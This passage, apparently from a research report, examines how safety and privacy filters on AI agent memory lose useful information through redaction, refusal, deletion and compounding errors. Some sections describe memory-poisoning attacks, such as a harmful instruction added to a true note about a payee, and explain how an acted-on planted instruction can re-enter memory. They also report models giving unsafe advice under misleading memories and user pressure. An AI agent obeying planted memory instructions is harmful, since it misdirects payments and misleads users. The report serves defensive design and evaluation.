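However, a deliberate policy affects the store in the same way as a classifier's mistakes. A policy against saving health details may work exactly as its designer intended and still produce a topic blind spot. The blind spot may even be larger, because a consistent policy refuses nearly every note on the subject, while a classifier refuses only some. Filters can sometimes save part of such a note by redacting it, but redaction has its own drawbacks.

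Users can get around the default by explicitly asking the agent to remember something, but only if they know about this option and think to use it. Suppose a user mentions, while asking for help with a work schedule, that he stopped drinking last year. He has no reason to add "please remember that." Three months later he asks for ideas for a celebration dinner, and the assistant suggests a wine pairing. If he had known the rule, he could have prevented this, but only by guessing that the fact would matter later. Agents with such a rule will therefore tend to remember more sensitive facts about users who understand how the memory works than about other users.

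## What is lost when a memory is redacted instead of refused?

An agent can still find a redacted note and use whatever remains of it, so redaction is an obvious compromise for the health details that some assistants avoid saving at all. How much redaction preserves depends mainly on what replaces the hidden details. In one experiment, replacing private details with asterisks cut an agent's accuracy from 68.62% to 26.75%. Replacing them with labelled stand-ins, which the user's own device could turn back into the originals, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

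### One note, four redactions

Suppose a user tells her assistant that Dr Okafor switched her to apixaban, a blood thinner, on 12 May. A privacy filter might hide the name, the drug and the date. The table shows the saved note after four kinds of redaction and how well an agent could then answer two questions. The answers follow from how the methods work and are not experimental results.

| Redaction | What the store holds | "Which drug did I switch to?" | "Has my medication changed?" |
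|---|---|---|---|
| None | `Dr Okafor switched the user to apixaban on 12 May` | Apixaban | Yes |
| Deletion | `switched the user to on` | No answer | Unclear |
| Generic mask | `*** switched the user to *** on ***` | No answer | Something changed |
| Typed placeholder | `PERSON_1 switched the user to DRUG_1 on DATE_1` | A drug whose name is hidden | Yes |
| Typed placeholder, restored on the device | The same text, with a private list on her phone | Apixaban | Yes |

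A typed placeholder such as "DRUG_1" replaces hidden information with its type and a number that distinguishes it from other items. An agent that reads this placeholder can say that it has a record of the drug but not its name. If the name had been deleted instead, the agent might see no sign that anything was missing.

In the last version, the phone keeps a list that matches each placeholder to its original value, and only the altered text goes to the memory service in the cloud. The phone replaces "DRUG_1" with "apixaban" when a reply comes back, but by then the cloud model has already produced its answer. If the user asks whether she can take ibuprofen, the text the model receives doesn't identify DRUG_1 as a blood thinner, so the model can't warn her that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. It also can't calculate how many weeks she has been taking a drug that she started on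 DATE_1.

Redacting a date can also change what a note means. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment instruction valid only until 30 June. The memory software omits the end date when it writes the note, and in July the agent pays an obsolete account. A filter that redacted dates could cause the same mistake.

Another option is to replace private details with realistic fake ones. In *A Case Study on the Impact of Anonymization Along the RAG Pipeline*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2026) compared this with other methods on 800 news articles, emails and court cases. They had a model summarise each altered document and measured how closely the result matched a summary of the original. Typed labels were among the methods that preserved the most, while fake details written by a language model preserved considerably less. Fake details in an agent's memory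 would also look true. Unless something restores the originals, the agent may tell the user that a doctor she has never met changed her prescription.

### Finding a redacted note

Memory software usually computes a note's embedding from the saved text, so redaction also affects search. Once "apixaban" is redacted from a note, a question that names the drug no longer shares that word with the note, and a system that also uses keyword search loses the keyword match entirely. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a privacy tool for language model users that replaces personal details in documents before indexing them and in queries before searching. If the same name always gets the same stand-in, the question and the note match again.

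Asterisks look the same for every hidden value. If the user changed drugs in January and again in May, both notes become "\*\*\* switched the user to \*\*\* on \*\*\*". Their embeddings are identical, so a search can't rank one above the other by relevance. Deduplication software might delete one of them, and the agent would lose the record of two separate changes. Numbered placeholders keep the notes distinct if the numbering stays consistent across sessions.

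These effects on search are inferences. Bodea and colleagues always retrieved the right document, so their study didn't test search. The experiment described next measured only the final answers.

### What MemPrivacy measured

In *MemPrivacy*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system like the one in the last row of the table. A small model on the user's device finds personal information and sorts it into four levels. Level 1 covers ordinary preferences and habits, which the system leaves alone. Level 2 covers information that can identify someone, such as a name or email address. Level 3 covers information that could cause serious harm if it leaked, such as a diagnosis or bank record, and level 4 covers information that gives direct access to something, such as a password.

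The researchers generated conversations for 200 synthetic users, half in Chinese and half in English. They trained the detector on 160 users and tested the whole system on the other 40, using 615 questions. They also used PersonaMem-v2, an existing benchmark of multiple-choice questions that mostly test whether an assistant has understood a user's preferences. GPT-4.1 managed the memories and answered the questions in three memory systems: Mem0, LangMem and Memobase. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the filter hid levels 2 to 4.

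| Test and memory system | No redaction | Asterisks | Generic numbered placeholders | Typed placeholders, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemPrivacy's own, Mem0 | 68.62 | 26.75 | 63.90 | 67.89 |
| MemPrivacy's own, LangMem | 65.37 | 38.70 | 58.70 | 64.07 |
| MemPrivacy's own, Memobase | 38.62 | 21.63 | 33.90 | 37.89 |
| PersonaMem-v2, Mem0 | 55.42 | 44.05 | 46.71 | 54.71 |
| PersonaMem-v2, LangMem | 50.98 | 38.01 | 48.31 | 49.38 |
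| PersonaMem-v2, Memobase | 54.35 | 46.18 | 48.49 | 53.11 |

Typed placeholders lower scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points in every row. With Mem0 on the main test, the drop is 0.73 points, or four or five questions out of 615, which could easily be chance.

The type label accounts for only part of the benefit. The paper describes only the asterisks as unrestored, which implies that the device also restored the generic placeholders. If so, numbering and restoring the hidden values gained Mem0 37 points on the main test, and naming their type added another 4. On PersonaMem-v2, however, numbering and restoration gained Mem0 less than 3 points, and the type label added 8. This is likely because the agent has to choose a suitable reply on that test, which depends more on understanding the notes than on repeating a hidden value.

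None of the filters refused notes outright, so the experiment doesn't show how much better redaction is than refusal. Replacing private details with asterisks might not be much better than refusing the note for questions about those details.

### The hidden value and everything else

Some of the loss from replacing text with asterisks is unavoidable. If a filter permanently hides the name of a drug, no agent can answer a question that asks for it. Losses on questions that don't ask for anything private are more worrying, because protecting privacy doesn't require them.

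Chen, Zhao and colleagues varied the share of test questions about private details from none to all. As the share rose, accuracy fell most when asterisks replaced those details, less with generic placeholders and least with typed ones, and the gaps between the methods widened. Much of the lost accuracy was therefore on questions about the hidden details. The main test exaggerates this loss because about 81% of its messages contain something private, compared with 22% in PersonaMem-v2, which the researchers consider closer to real use.

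Results on PersonaMem-v2 suggest that redaction also hurts accuracy on other questions. Replacing details with asterisks lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points, even though the filter leaves ordinary preferences alone. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because some questions concern health conditions or therapy, and the researchers don't report how many depended on a hidden detail.

There is more direct evidence from a test called MemJoin, in which the secret is a connection between two facts from different sessions. As *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) explains, the agent can complete each task without revealing that connection. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, report the results for 287 cases with A-Mem, a memory system that links related notes:

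- Masking values in the retrieved notes cut disclosure of the secret from 13.9% to 0%, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%.
- Removing only the cues that connected the notes cut disclosure to 5.6% and left completion at 19.2%, although the agent refused more often.

Masking hid details that the agent needed for its work, although only the connection between them had to stay private. The test masked notes when the agent read them, not when it saved them. A write filter that hid the same values would probably do at least as much damage, because the agent couldn't get them back for another task.

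Redaction can also improve answers. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency's technical support assistant that searches old support tickets. The assistant's answers improved after its developers replaced usernames, project codes and similar identifiers with typed placeholders in 81% of the tickets. The model had sometimes copied a previous client's details into its reply, but with placeholders it wrote a template for the current client to fill in. Redaction helps here because the old tickets are useful as examples, whereas a personal assistant usually needs the details of one user's life.

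### How much depends on the detector

Typed placeholders also needed a good detector to achieve their good results. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues replaced only their own detector with DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, Mem0's accuracy on the main test fell from 67.89% to 37.58%. With GPT-5.2 it fell to 32.21%, not far above the result for asterisks. LangMem's accuracy fell less, to 58.05% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Think and 54.03% with GPT-5.2.

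The researchers attribute this to less accurate detection, but they don't show which errors caused the losses. Hiding too much or labelling the same thing inconsistently is a more likely cause than missing a private detail, which leaves the text intact and harms only privacy. If a detector calls apixaban DRUG_1 in one message and TREATMENT_1 in another, the agent can't tell that they are the same drug. GPT-5.2 did tend to flag too much, with a precision of 65.40%, compared with 86.86% for the best MemPrivacy model.

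That comparison favours MemPrivacy's detector, because its developers also built the main benchmark and trained the detector on conversations from the same generator. An operator with different users and kinds of private information might get results closer to those of the general models. The results on PersonaMem-v2, which the detector was not trained on, are somewhat reassuring. On that benchmark, the general models lowered Mem0's score by 5 to 6 points, while MemPrivacy's detector lowered it by less than one.

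Even a perfect detector wouldn't make the notes fully private. Lin, Wang and Zhang point out that someone could infer a hidden attribute from placeholders that appear together or from what the agent does. If the notes record that DRUG_1 requires regular blood tests and that the user should avoid cranberry juice, a pharmacist could make a good guess at the drug.

### Removing a fact from every copy

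Redaction also has to remove every copy of the information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* by planting artificial secret codes, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in chat histories. The memory system saved both the raw messages and a summary of their key facts. The researchers then deleted the secrets in several ways and tried to make the agent reveal them.

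When secrets were deleted only from the raw messages, the agent still revealed about 20% of them from its summaries, the same as with no deletion. Three other methods reduced this to zero: writing a new summary from the cleaned messages, deleting the secret from both the messages and the summary, and replacing it with a redaction mark in both. This part of the study had only 50 cases and counted a leak only if the agent repeated a secret code exactly. A real secret, such as an illness, could remain in memory in different words.

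Ordinary memory upkeep can also act as a rough form of redaction. Summarising removed many secrets without any deletion. Across 500 histories, the share of codes that Gemma 3 12B revealed fell from 73% with raw messages to 29% with summaries, while its accuracy on questions about the user fell from 57% to 52%.

An assistant can also infer a fact from other notes after every statement of it has been deleted. If a user asks her assistant to forget that she is pregnant, it may still have notes about folic acid, a midwife's appointment and giving up wine. *MemCut* (2026) counts a fact as forgotten only if the system deletes every statement of it and removes at least one note from each combination of other notes that implies it. Each note removed from these combinations is a harmless memory that the user may want later.

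Deleting everything connected to a secret can be very expensive. Lin, Wang and Zhang built 24 small A-Mem stores, removed a planted marker in different ways, and checked whether the agent could still recall an unrelated fact:

- Deleting only the original record left the marker in 1 store and the unrelated fact in 16.
- Deleting every linked record left neither in any store.
- Building the store again as if the marker had never existed left the marker in none and the unrelated fact in 22.

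The second method failed so badly because A-Mem had linked all five of the initial records, and the deletion removed them all.

### When "forget" means "remember"

Agents can also misunderstand a request to remove something. In *Reglos*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that an early version of their personal assistant responded to "please forget that I take sertraline" (an antidepressant) by saving the fact as an emphasised memory. The instructions for extracting notes had led the model to treat the message as a request to remember.

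They fixed this by marking the matching facts as expired, recording the request, and telling the model not to rely on anything the user had asked it to forget. The assistant answered none of nine test questions correctly before the change and eight afterwards. On a separate set, it answered 12 of 14 correctly. The right answer to these questions is the one that doesn't use the forgotten fact, so an assistant with no memory could also do well.

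Lin, Wang and Zhang note that the repair stops the assistant from using the fact but doesn't erase it. Reglos never rewrites the text of a stored fact, and it shows the model the user's requests to forget. If one of those requests names sertraline, the model presumably still reads the word each time.

A later version withholds all the user's memories and answers without them if the conversation most relevant to a question is tied to a request to forget. This could easily hide harmless memories too, but the effect on ordinary questions seems to have been small. The rule, a newly trained retriever and other changes together raised accuracy on forgetting from 64.4% to 78.1%, while accuracy on the user's own preferences barely changed, from 65.6% to 66.1%.

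### Cutting an attack out of a true note

Some security filters cut the dangerous part out of a suspect note and save the rest. This could work well on the note "Martin Hale's account is closed; ignore his invoices." Removing the command would leave the fact that his account is closed, which is enough for the agent to advise against paying. But if the whole note were "Ignore invoices from Martin Hale," the filter would have nothing left to save.

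Redaction is harder when an attacker has added something to a true note, such as "Martin Hale's account is closed; send his refunds to the new address." Both halves are plausible, and the filter has to work out which one is false. Munirathinam (2026) proposed *memorywire*, a common format for agent memory, and tested how well a store could recover from such attacks by planting 30 harmful entries of five kinds and comparing seven ways of cleaning them up. The score rewards removing the attacks, keeping useful memories and preventing the attacks from coming back, so doing nothing and deleting everything both score zero.

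The best method deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64 out of 1. It removed four of the five kinds of attack but failed on harmful instructions inside true notes from trusted sources. No automatic method removed any of these instructions without also destroying legitimate memories. Munirathinam's recovery tool therefore quarantines such notes for a person to review. The tool acts on whole entries, so the result leaves open whether a language model could cut out the harmful sentence and keep the rest. Munirathinam also created the benchmark, and the test covered only 30 entries.

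Chen, Xie and colleagues poisoned the memories of 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, then asked each agent to repair its own memory by editing or deleting notes. The agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases. They did so while keeping every required harmless memory intact in only 56.1% of all cases, and in the remaining 30.2% they also lost something the user needed.

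With the same memory system (A-Mem) and the same model (GPT-5.5), the agent OpenClaw made a clean repair in 93.26% of cases, while Hermes did so in 23.97%. Careful rewriting is therefore possible, at least when an agent can read the whole store. A write filter usually has access only to the new note, so it may be less able to identify which part is true.

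## Do small losses grow as the agent keeps running and learning?

Small losses can grow because the notes an agent retrieves affect what it does, and records of what it does become new notes. Researchers have seen mistakes spread through this loop in several kinds of agent. No published experiment appears to have tracked the harmless notes that a safety filter blocks, so we have to infer the long-term effect of losing them from studies of wrong answers, outdated policies and missing records of failure. Some of the same evidence suggests that a blocked fact can still enter memory later.

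### How one missing note leads to others

Suppose that in March a write filter refused the note saying Martin Hale's account was closed. In June the invoice agent pays him and saves the record "Paid Martin Hale's June invoice, no problems." When his July invoice arrives, the agent retrieves that record and pays again. The filter made one mistake, but the store now lacks a true note and contains a misleading precedent, and the agent will soon add a second.

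How much such losses grow depends on how many further losses each one causes. If each causes r others on average, one refusal eventually produces 1 + r + r² + … losses, or 1 / (1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 1.25 if r is 0.2 and 2 if r is 0.5, but it grows without limit if r reaches 1. Nobody has measured r for a safety filter. It probably varies a lot between notes, since an agent that pays invoices every month has many more chances to repeat a mistake than one that plans a single holiday.

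### Agents copy what they remember

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on network devices. Each began with 100 or 180 examples and could save its finished tasks as more examples. The researchers compared four policies: saving nothing new, saving everything, saving what a language model approved (coarse selection), and saving only outputs that matched the known correct answer closely enough (strict selection). The table shows each agent's success rate in per cent.

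| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Coarse selection | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict selection | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving everything was worse than learning nothing, and strict selection was best for all three agents. The strict filter added only about 900 records from the health agent's 2,392 tasks, so a filter can reject more than half of what an agent proposes and still help, provided it rejects the right records.

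This happens because agents imitate the examples they retrieve. The more closely a new task resembled a remembered one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the remembered output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They used GPT-4o-mini for most of the work but found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The quality of the remembered examples, good or bad, therefore carries over to the new ones the agent produces.

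To see how much the bad examples mattered, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced its own past outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately under every policy. With coarse or no selection, the performance gap between the original and corrected memory widened as the agent kept running, as one would expect if errors in memory lead to more errors. With strict selection, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

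A poor judge did more damage when it also decided what to delete. Xiong and colleagues tried removing records that had repeatedly led to bad results. With the strict judge, this raised the health agent's accuracy from 38.89% to 42.65%. With the coarse judge, it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, probably because the judge misread results and threw away useful examples.

These filters checked whether an output was correct, whereas a safety filter checks whether a note looks dangerous. The strict filter helped because the notes it rejected were wrong. The notes a safety filter rejects by mistake are often true and useful, so rejecting them doesn't bring the same benefit.

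Experience-following also suggests that a constant refusal rate can produce a growing gap in skill. Suppose an agent helps a security team with network tests and travel bookings, and the filter refuses most records of the tests. The agent gets better at booking travel as good examples accumulate, but it still approaches each network test almost as a beginner. The difference in skill grows over the year even though the filter gets no stricter. This is an inference, though it fits a warning in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) that missing or poorly matched experience can make an agent worse at new tasks.

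### Errors that outlive the note they came from

Many agents save general rules as well as records of particular tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a wrong rule can lead to another. The agent follows the rule, the record of the task shows it doing so, and the software later draws a new rule from that record. If someone deletes the original rule, the record and the new rule remain. The same could happen to the invoice agent if it concluded from its two payments that Hale's invoices need no checking. Restoring the owner's accurate note would not remove this false rule.

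The evidence for this chain is suggestive at best. Wang and colleagues traced which rules were in an agent's context when it produced the records that later rules were based on. They flagged a rule if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved that rule. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But both rules could have been flagged because the agent retrieved them on hard tasks, and the published results don't include the number of rules in each group.

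Losing a good rule can hurt an agent's performance immediately. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues gave an agent 30 tasks with useful skills, with incorrect versions of the same skills, or with none. It completed 40% with the useful skills, 23% with none and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with having no skills, the agent completed about five more tasks with the useful ones and only one fewer with the incorrect ones. These numbers are rough because there were only 30 tasks, and an attacker's note could do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. Still, refusing a doubtful skill may not always be the cautious choice.

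The same study used GPT-5.5 to screen each new skill before saving it, which raised a shopping agent's final success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But skills that pass a check can evidently still hurt performance. Another agent normally worked out fresh guidance from its past records for each task, and its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when it was given the approved skills.

Repetition alone doesn't always make an agent worse. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave nine models memories that mixed sound and misleading advice, asked three rounds of related questions, and saved each answer as a new memory. The models' average share of unsafe responses was 75.9% in the first round, 75.2% in the second and 80.1% in the third. When the researchers added a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers, the averages were 71.6%, 84.9% and 87.8%.

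The small rise without feedback may not come from memory. On the tool-use tasks, one model, Qwen3-32B, also got worse from round to round without memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. The much larger rise with feedback suggests that the loop needs consistent pressure in one direction. A filter that always refuses the same kind of note also applies consistent pressure, but it keeps notes out instead of rewarding bad ones. Three rounds are also too few to show what happens over months.

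### A policy that came back

Information can return to memory after a filter has removed it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, studied memory systems that mark outdated facts as revoked but keep them. In one case, an old policy allows a software release after one reviewer's approval, and a new policy forbids this. Agents using Graphiti, one of the systems tested, saw both policies and made the unsafe choice in 44.2% of trials. A read filter that hid revoked records reduced that rate to zero.

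The researchers then let the agent write to its memory. A first agent read the store without the filter, and whenever it made the unsafe choice, the researchers saved its decision as a journal entry. Later agents faced related tasks with the filter on. The filter still hid the old policy, but the journal entry was a new record that nobody had revoked. The table shows the percentage of later agents that made the unsafe choice, counting only runs in which the first agent had made it.

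| How the decision entered the store | First later task | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved directly as a record | 71.6 | 79.5 | 83.1 |
| Through Graphiti's usual extraction | 7.5 | 7.8 | 12.8 |

The gap between the rows comes mostly from how few decisions Graphiti kept as current records. Its extraction process saved 43 of 358 decisions and marked 21 of those as superseded. In the 22 runs where a decision remained a current record, the next agent made the unsafe choice 19 times despite the filter. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions is closer to the first row.

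Filtering from the start prevented the problem. In a separate experiment where three agents shared a store and the filter covered every read, none made an unsafe choice in 810 runs. The journal was harmful because one agent had already acted on the old policy before the filter took effect.

### Can a refused fact return and repair the loss?

A harmless fact that a write filter blocked could in principle return by the same route. The filter usually keeps a note out of the store but doesn't remove the message from the conversation, so in March the invoice agent can still read the owner's message and act on it. It might take Hale off the list of approved payees and save a record of the change. That record doesn't contain the word "ignore", so it could pass a keyword filter that blocked the original note. In June the record would be nearly as useful as the note about his closed account. Shen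 and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they tested outdated policies and a read filter. Nobody seems to have tested whether true facts blocked by a write filter return this way.

This kind of repair would work better for some facts than others. The agent has to act on the fact straight away, and a penicillin allergy mentioned in passing gives it nothing to do. The memory software then has to keep a record of the action, which Graphiti's extraction did for only 12% of decisions. The recovered information may also be incomplete. If the agent ordered a lower dose of blood thinner, it could later see from a record of the order which tablets the user takes, but perhaps not that her doctor changed the dose or why.

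A designer can't simply make this route easier, because attackers can use it equally well. If an agent acts on a planted instruction before the filter blocks it from being saved, the agent's own account of what it did can carry the instruction into memory.

Users can also repair a loss by complaining. If the agent pays Hale, the owner may notice and explain again that the account is closed, giving the filter a new memory to check. But he may well use the same words as before, and the filter may reject them again. Users can also complain only after the mistake has done harm, and only if they notice it. For example, a doctor who hears that a patient has had few side effects has no obvious reason to suspect that the agent has forgotten most of them.

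### Remembering only successes

Safety filters may be more likely to block records of failure than records of success. A useful note about a failure might quote an error message, describe a dangerous command or repeat the text of a scam that fooled the agent, while a note about a success can be as simple as "Invoice sent." No study has compared how often filters refuse each kind of note, but researchers have tested what happens when an agent's memory contains only one kind. Many systems are designed to learn only from successes.

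*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) reports a direct comparison with GPT-5.5. The agent had to find the right tools among hundreds, choose between them and call them correctly, often from a vaguely worded request. After every 20 tasks, a model reviewed their records and wrote general lessons about what had worked and what hadn't. The same task could yield both kinds of lesson, since a successful attempt may include mistakes. The researchers evaluated 720 tasks under each condition.

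| Lessons in memory | Needed tools found (%) | Correct tool calls (%) | Turns per task | Correct final answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 50.5 | 6.1 | 68.1 |
| From failures | 81.0 | 49.0 | 6.3 | 71.0 |
| From successes | 78.7 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 72.2 |
| From both | 81.1 | 53.7 | 5.5 | 73.2 |

Lessons from failures made the agent search more widely, and lessons from successes made it more efficient. Without the lessons from failures, the share of needed tools it found was 2.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference. Its final answers were one point less accurate, which could be chance. The agent with both kinds of lesson also had room for twice as many lessons, so some of its advantage may come from having more of them.

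One task shows why finding the right tools matters. A user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, links to resources on diversity, and an example of how to use the word "excellent". The agent without memory made a single broad search, found only a dictionary tool, and invented plausible links to diversity resources. The agent with both kinds of lesson searched separately for each item and found all three tools.

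*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested memories built from an agent's successful attempts, its failed attempts, or both, on crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like world and on simulated science experiments. Agents did better with lessons from failures alone than from successes alone, and best with both. But when agents had only the lessons from failures, without the records behind them, they failed 9.3% of the crafting tasks and 9.4% of the science tasks that they normally solved. Some of these failures are ordinary variation, because agents without any memory failed 9.7% of such tasks when the researchers ran them again across a wider set of tests.

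These results seem to conflict with those of Xiong and colleagues, whose strict filter kept only successes and worked best. The difference is probably due to the form of the memory. Their agents retrieved complete past outputs and copied them, so a stored failure could be repeated, while the other agents read lessons that explained what to avoid. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) supports this explanation. Successes alone worked best when the memory held shortened records of past attempts, but when it held general principles, one of the two models did best with failures alone.

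An agent that remembers too few failures can also give overly optimistic advice. When Xie and colleagues examined unsafe answers, they found that models tended to play down the risk of high-risk investments if their memories described people who had made money on them and none who had lost it. A filter that refused distressing stories about debt could create the same imbalance, although the memories in the study were deliberately misleading.

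Retrieval can compensate for an imbalance only while the store still has enough failures. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, worked this out for agents that share a memory while managing a mobile network. Suppose relevance alone would retrieve S successes for every failure. If the system adds a bonus d to the score of each failure, and the chance of retrieving a record grows exponentially with its score, the ratio becomes

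successes / failures = S × e^(−d)

In one simulated store, S was 9.91, so a bonus of about 2.29 should have led the system to retrieve equal numbers of successes and failures. For small bonuses, the simulation matched the formula closely. But at a bonus of 3, where the formula predicts about one success for every two failures, the system still retrieved 1.6 successes per failure because the candidates included too few failures. If a system retrieves five records and only one candidate is a failure, at least four of the five must be successes, whatever the bonus.

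Chergui and colleagues argue that this imbalance can make itself worse. An agent that sees few failures chooses actions accordingly, and the store then records fewer of the failures the agent most needs to learn from. Their simulation used a fixed decision rule instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how strongly a real agent would respond. The simplest kind of memory they simulated retrieved only the latest records, and leaving out nearly everything older was a bigger problem than the missing failures.

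### Learning that changes the model

So far, only the agent's notes have changed. But developers can also train a model on an agent's past work, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, treats such training as another way for an agent to keep what it has learned. Research on training can therefore suggest how a biased selection of memories might affect a model, although much of it predates agents of this kind.

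The closest parallel is the replay buffer, a small sample of old examples that developers mix into later training. It reduces a neural network's tendency to forget earlier tasks as it learns new ones. A common method, reservoir sampling, gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer, so rare classes get few places. If one example in 250 belongs to a rare class, a buffer of 500 will contain two such examples on average and has a 13% chance of containing none.

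A filter in front of the buffer makes this worse. If it rejects half of the rare examples and nothing else, the average number in the buffer falls to one and the chance of having none rises to 37%. The network may then stop recognising the class, even though the filter has removed only 0.2% of all the data. Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, balanced the buffer across classes to address the problem of rare ones. Chergui and colleagues similarly reserve space for failures in their agents' memory. But reserved space doesn't help if the filter has rejected every example that could fill it.

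### What filtered training data has done to models

Early filters on the text used to train language models, like some memory filters, rejected text because it contained suspicious words. C4, a large collection of web pages, left out every page containing a word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation, many of which were neither offensive nor sexual.

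Filters that judge content rather than match a word list can still have side effects. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models on differently filtered text. Removing toxic text made models less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. Something similar could plausibly happen in agent memory. If a filter refuses every note that quotes a phishing email, the agent has no saved example to compare with the next one.

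In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of toxic text. The models that had seen more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. With that correction, they had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. The result depends on the correction, and an agent that simply reads a harmful note from its memory has no such step.

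Filtering can also create a blind spot on purpose, one deep enough to be a useful safeguard, with little loss of other abilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted learning it through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text.

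The same models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in their context. A gap in the weights is hard to fill by retraining, at least if the filtering was thorough, but a gap in an agent's memory disappears as soon as someone restores the note and the agent retrieves it. Carefully filtering a model's training data also doesn't remove the need for a filter on its memory, because a stored note could supply what the training left out.

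Filtering memory also differs from filtering training data because memory can hold private facts that are recorded nowhere else. A model can still learn about blood thinners from thousands of other web pages after a filter removes one, but if a write filter refuses the only note about which blood thinner a user takes, the agent has no other source for that fact. However, an agent can use a fact stored only once, whereas a single training example usually has little effect on a model's weights. The main finding from training-data research that carries over to memory is that a filter can look accurate overall yet remove far more from some people and subjects than from others.

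### When filtered memories become training data

If a developer trains a model on a filtered memory store, the gaps carry over into the weights, where they are harder to find and repair. Restoring a refused note then fixes future retrieval but doesn't undo what the model has learned. If the store contains many conversations in which the agent gave a typical dose because it had no record of the real one, the model may also learn to give a typical dose. These are inferences, because no published study appears to have trained a model on an agent's memories with and without a safety filter.

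Repeated training could make the losses compound. In the earlier medication example, the filter reduced medication's share of the store from 5.0% to 4.1%. Suppose a developer trains the agent on that store, medication makes up the same 4.1% of the agent's new activity, and the filter screens the new notes at the same rates. After five such rounds, medication would make up 1.7% of the store. Wang and colleagues cite studies of a related effect, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output become less faithful to the original data. They also note that training a model differs from updating an external memory.

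The calculation assumes that the agent's training determines what it does next, which is only partly true. A user with a prescription will keep mentioning her medication whatever the agent has learned, so notes about it should stay near 5% of the candidates and the loss near its first-round level. Losses are more likely to compound when the agent chooses its own activity, such as which tools to try, which sources to read or which problems to practise on. An agent that has learned little about a subject may explore it less and so produce fewer candidate notes about it.

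## How can an operator tell that filters have changed the memory?

An operator can detect a filter's effect on memory by recording every decision the filter makes, estimating how many refused notes were harmless, and testing whether the agent behaves differently when those notes are restored. Inspecting the store isn't enough, because a refused note may leave no trace there. Nor is watching for a rise in refusals. If the agent explores a subject less and proposes fewer notes about it, refusals may fall as the problem gets worse.

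No published study appears to have carried out a complete audit of this kind, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

| Step | What it can show | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Log every decision | What the filter refused and why | Yes, in several agent systems |
| Compare refusal rates by topic | Which subjects lose the most notes | Apparently not for agent memory |
| Review a random sample of refused notes | How many refusals were mistakes | Yes, for a read filter |
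| Submit matched harmless notes | What triggers a refusal | Yes, for injection detectors and a check on evidence |
| Build a shadow store | How the filter changes answers and actions | Yes, for answers to benchmark questions |
| Restore a refused note | Whether its absence changed a decision | Only for facts that researchers had removed themselves |

### Log every decision

The log needs an entry for every candidate memory, including those the filter accepts, so that the operator can calculate a refusal rate. Each entry should give the decision, the rule or score behind it, the filter's version, and the memory's source and topic. If several filters run in sequence, the entry should also name the one that refused the memory, since the later filters won't have checked it.

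The version matters because a filter can change without the operator doing anything. Bhowmik used a model hosted by its developer and had no way to keep it at one version, and the notes it extracted changed during his project. A filter built on such a model could suddenly become stricter.

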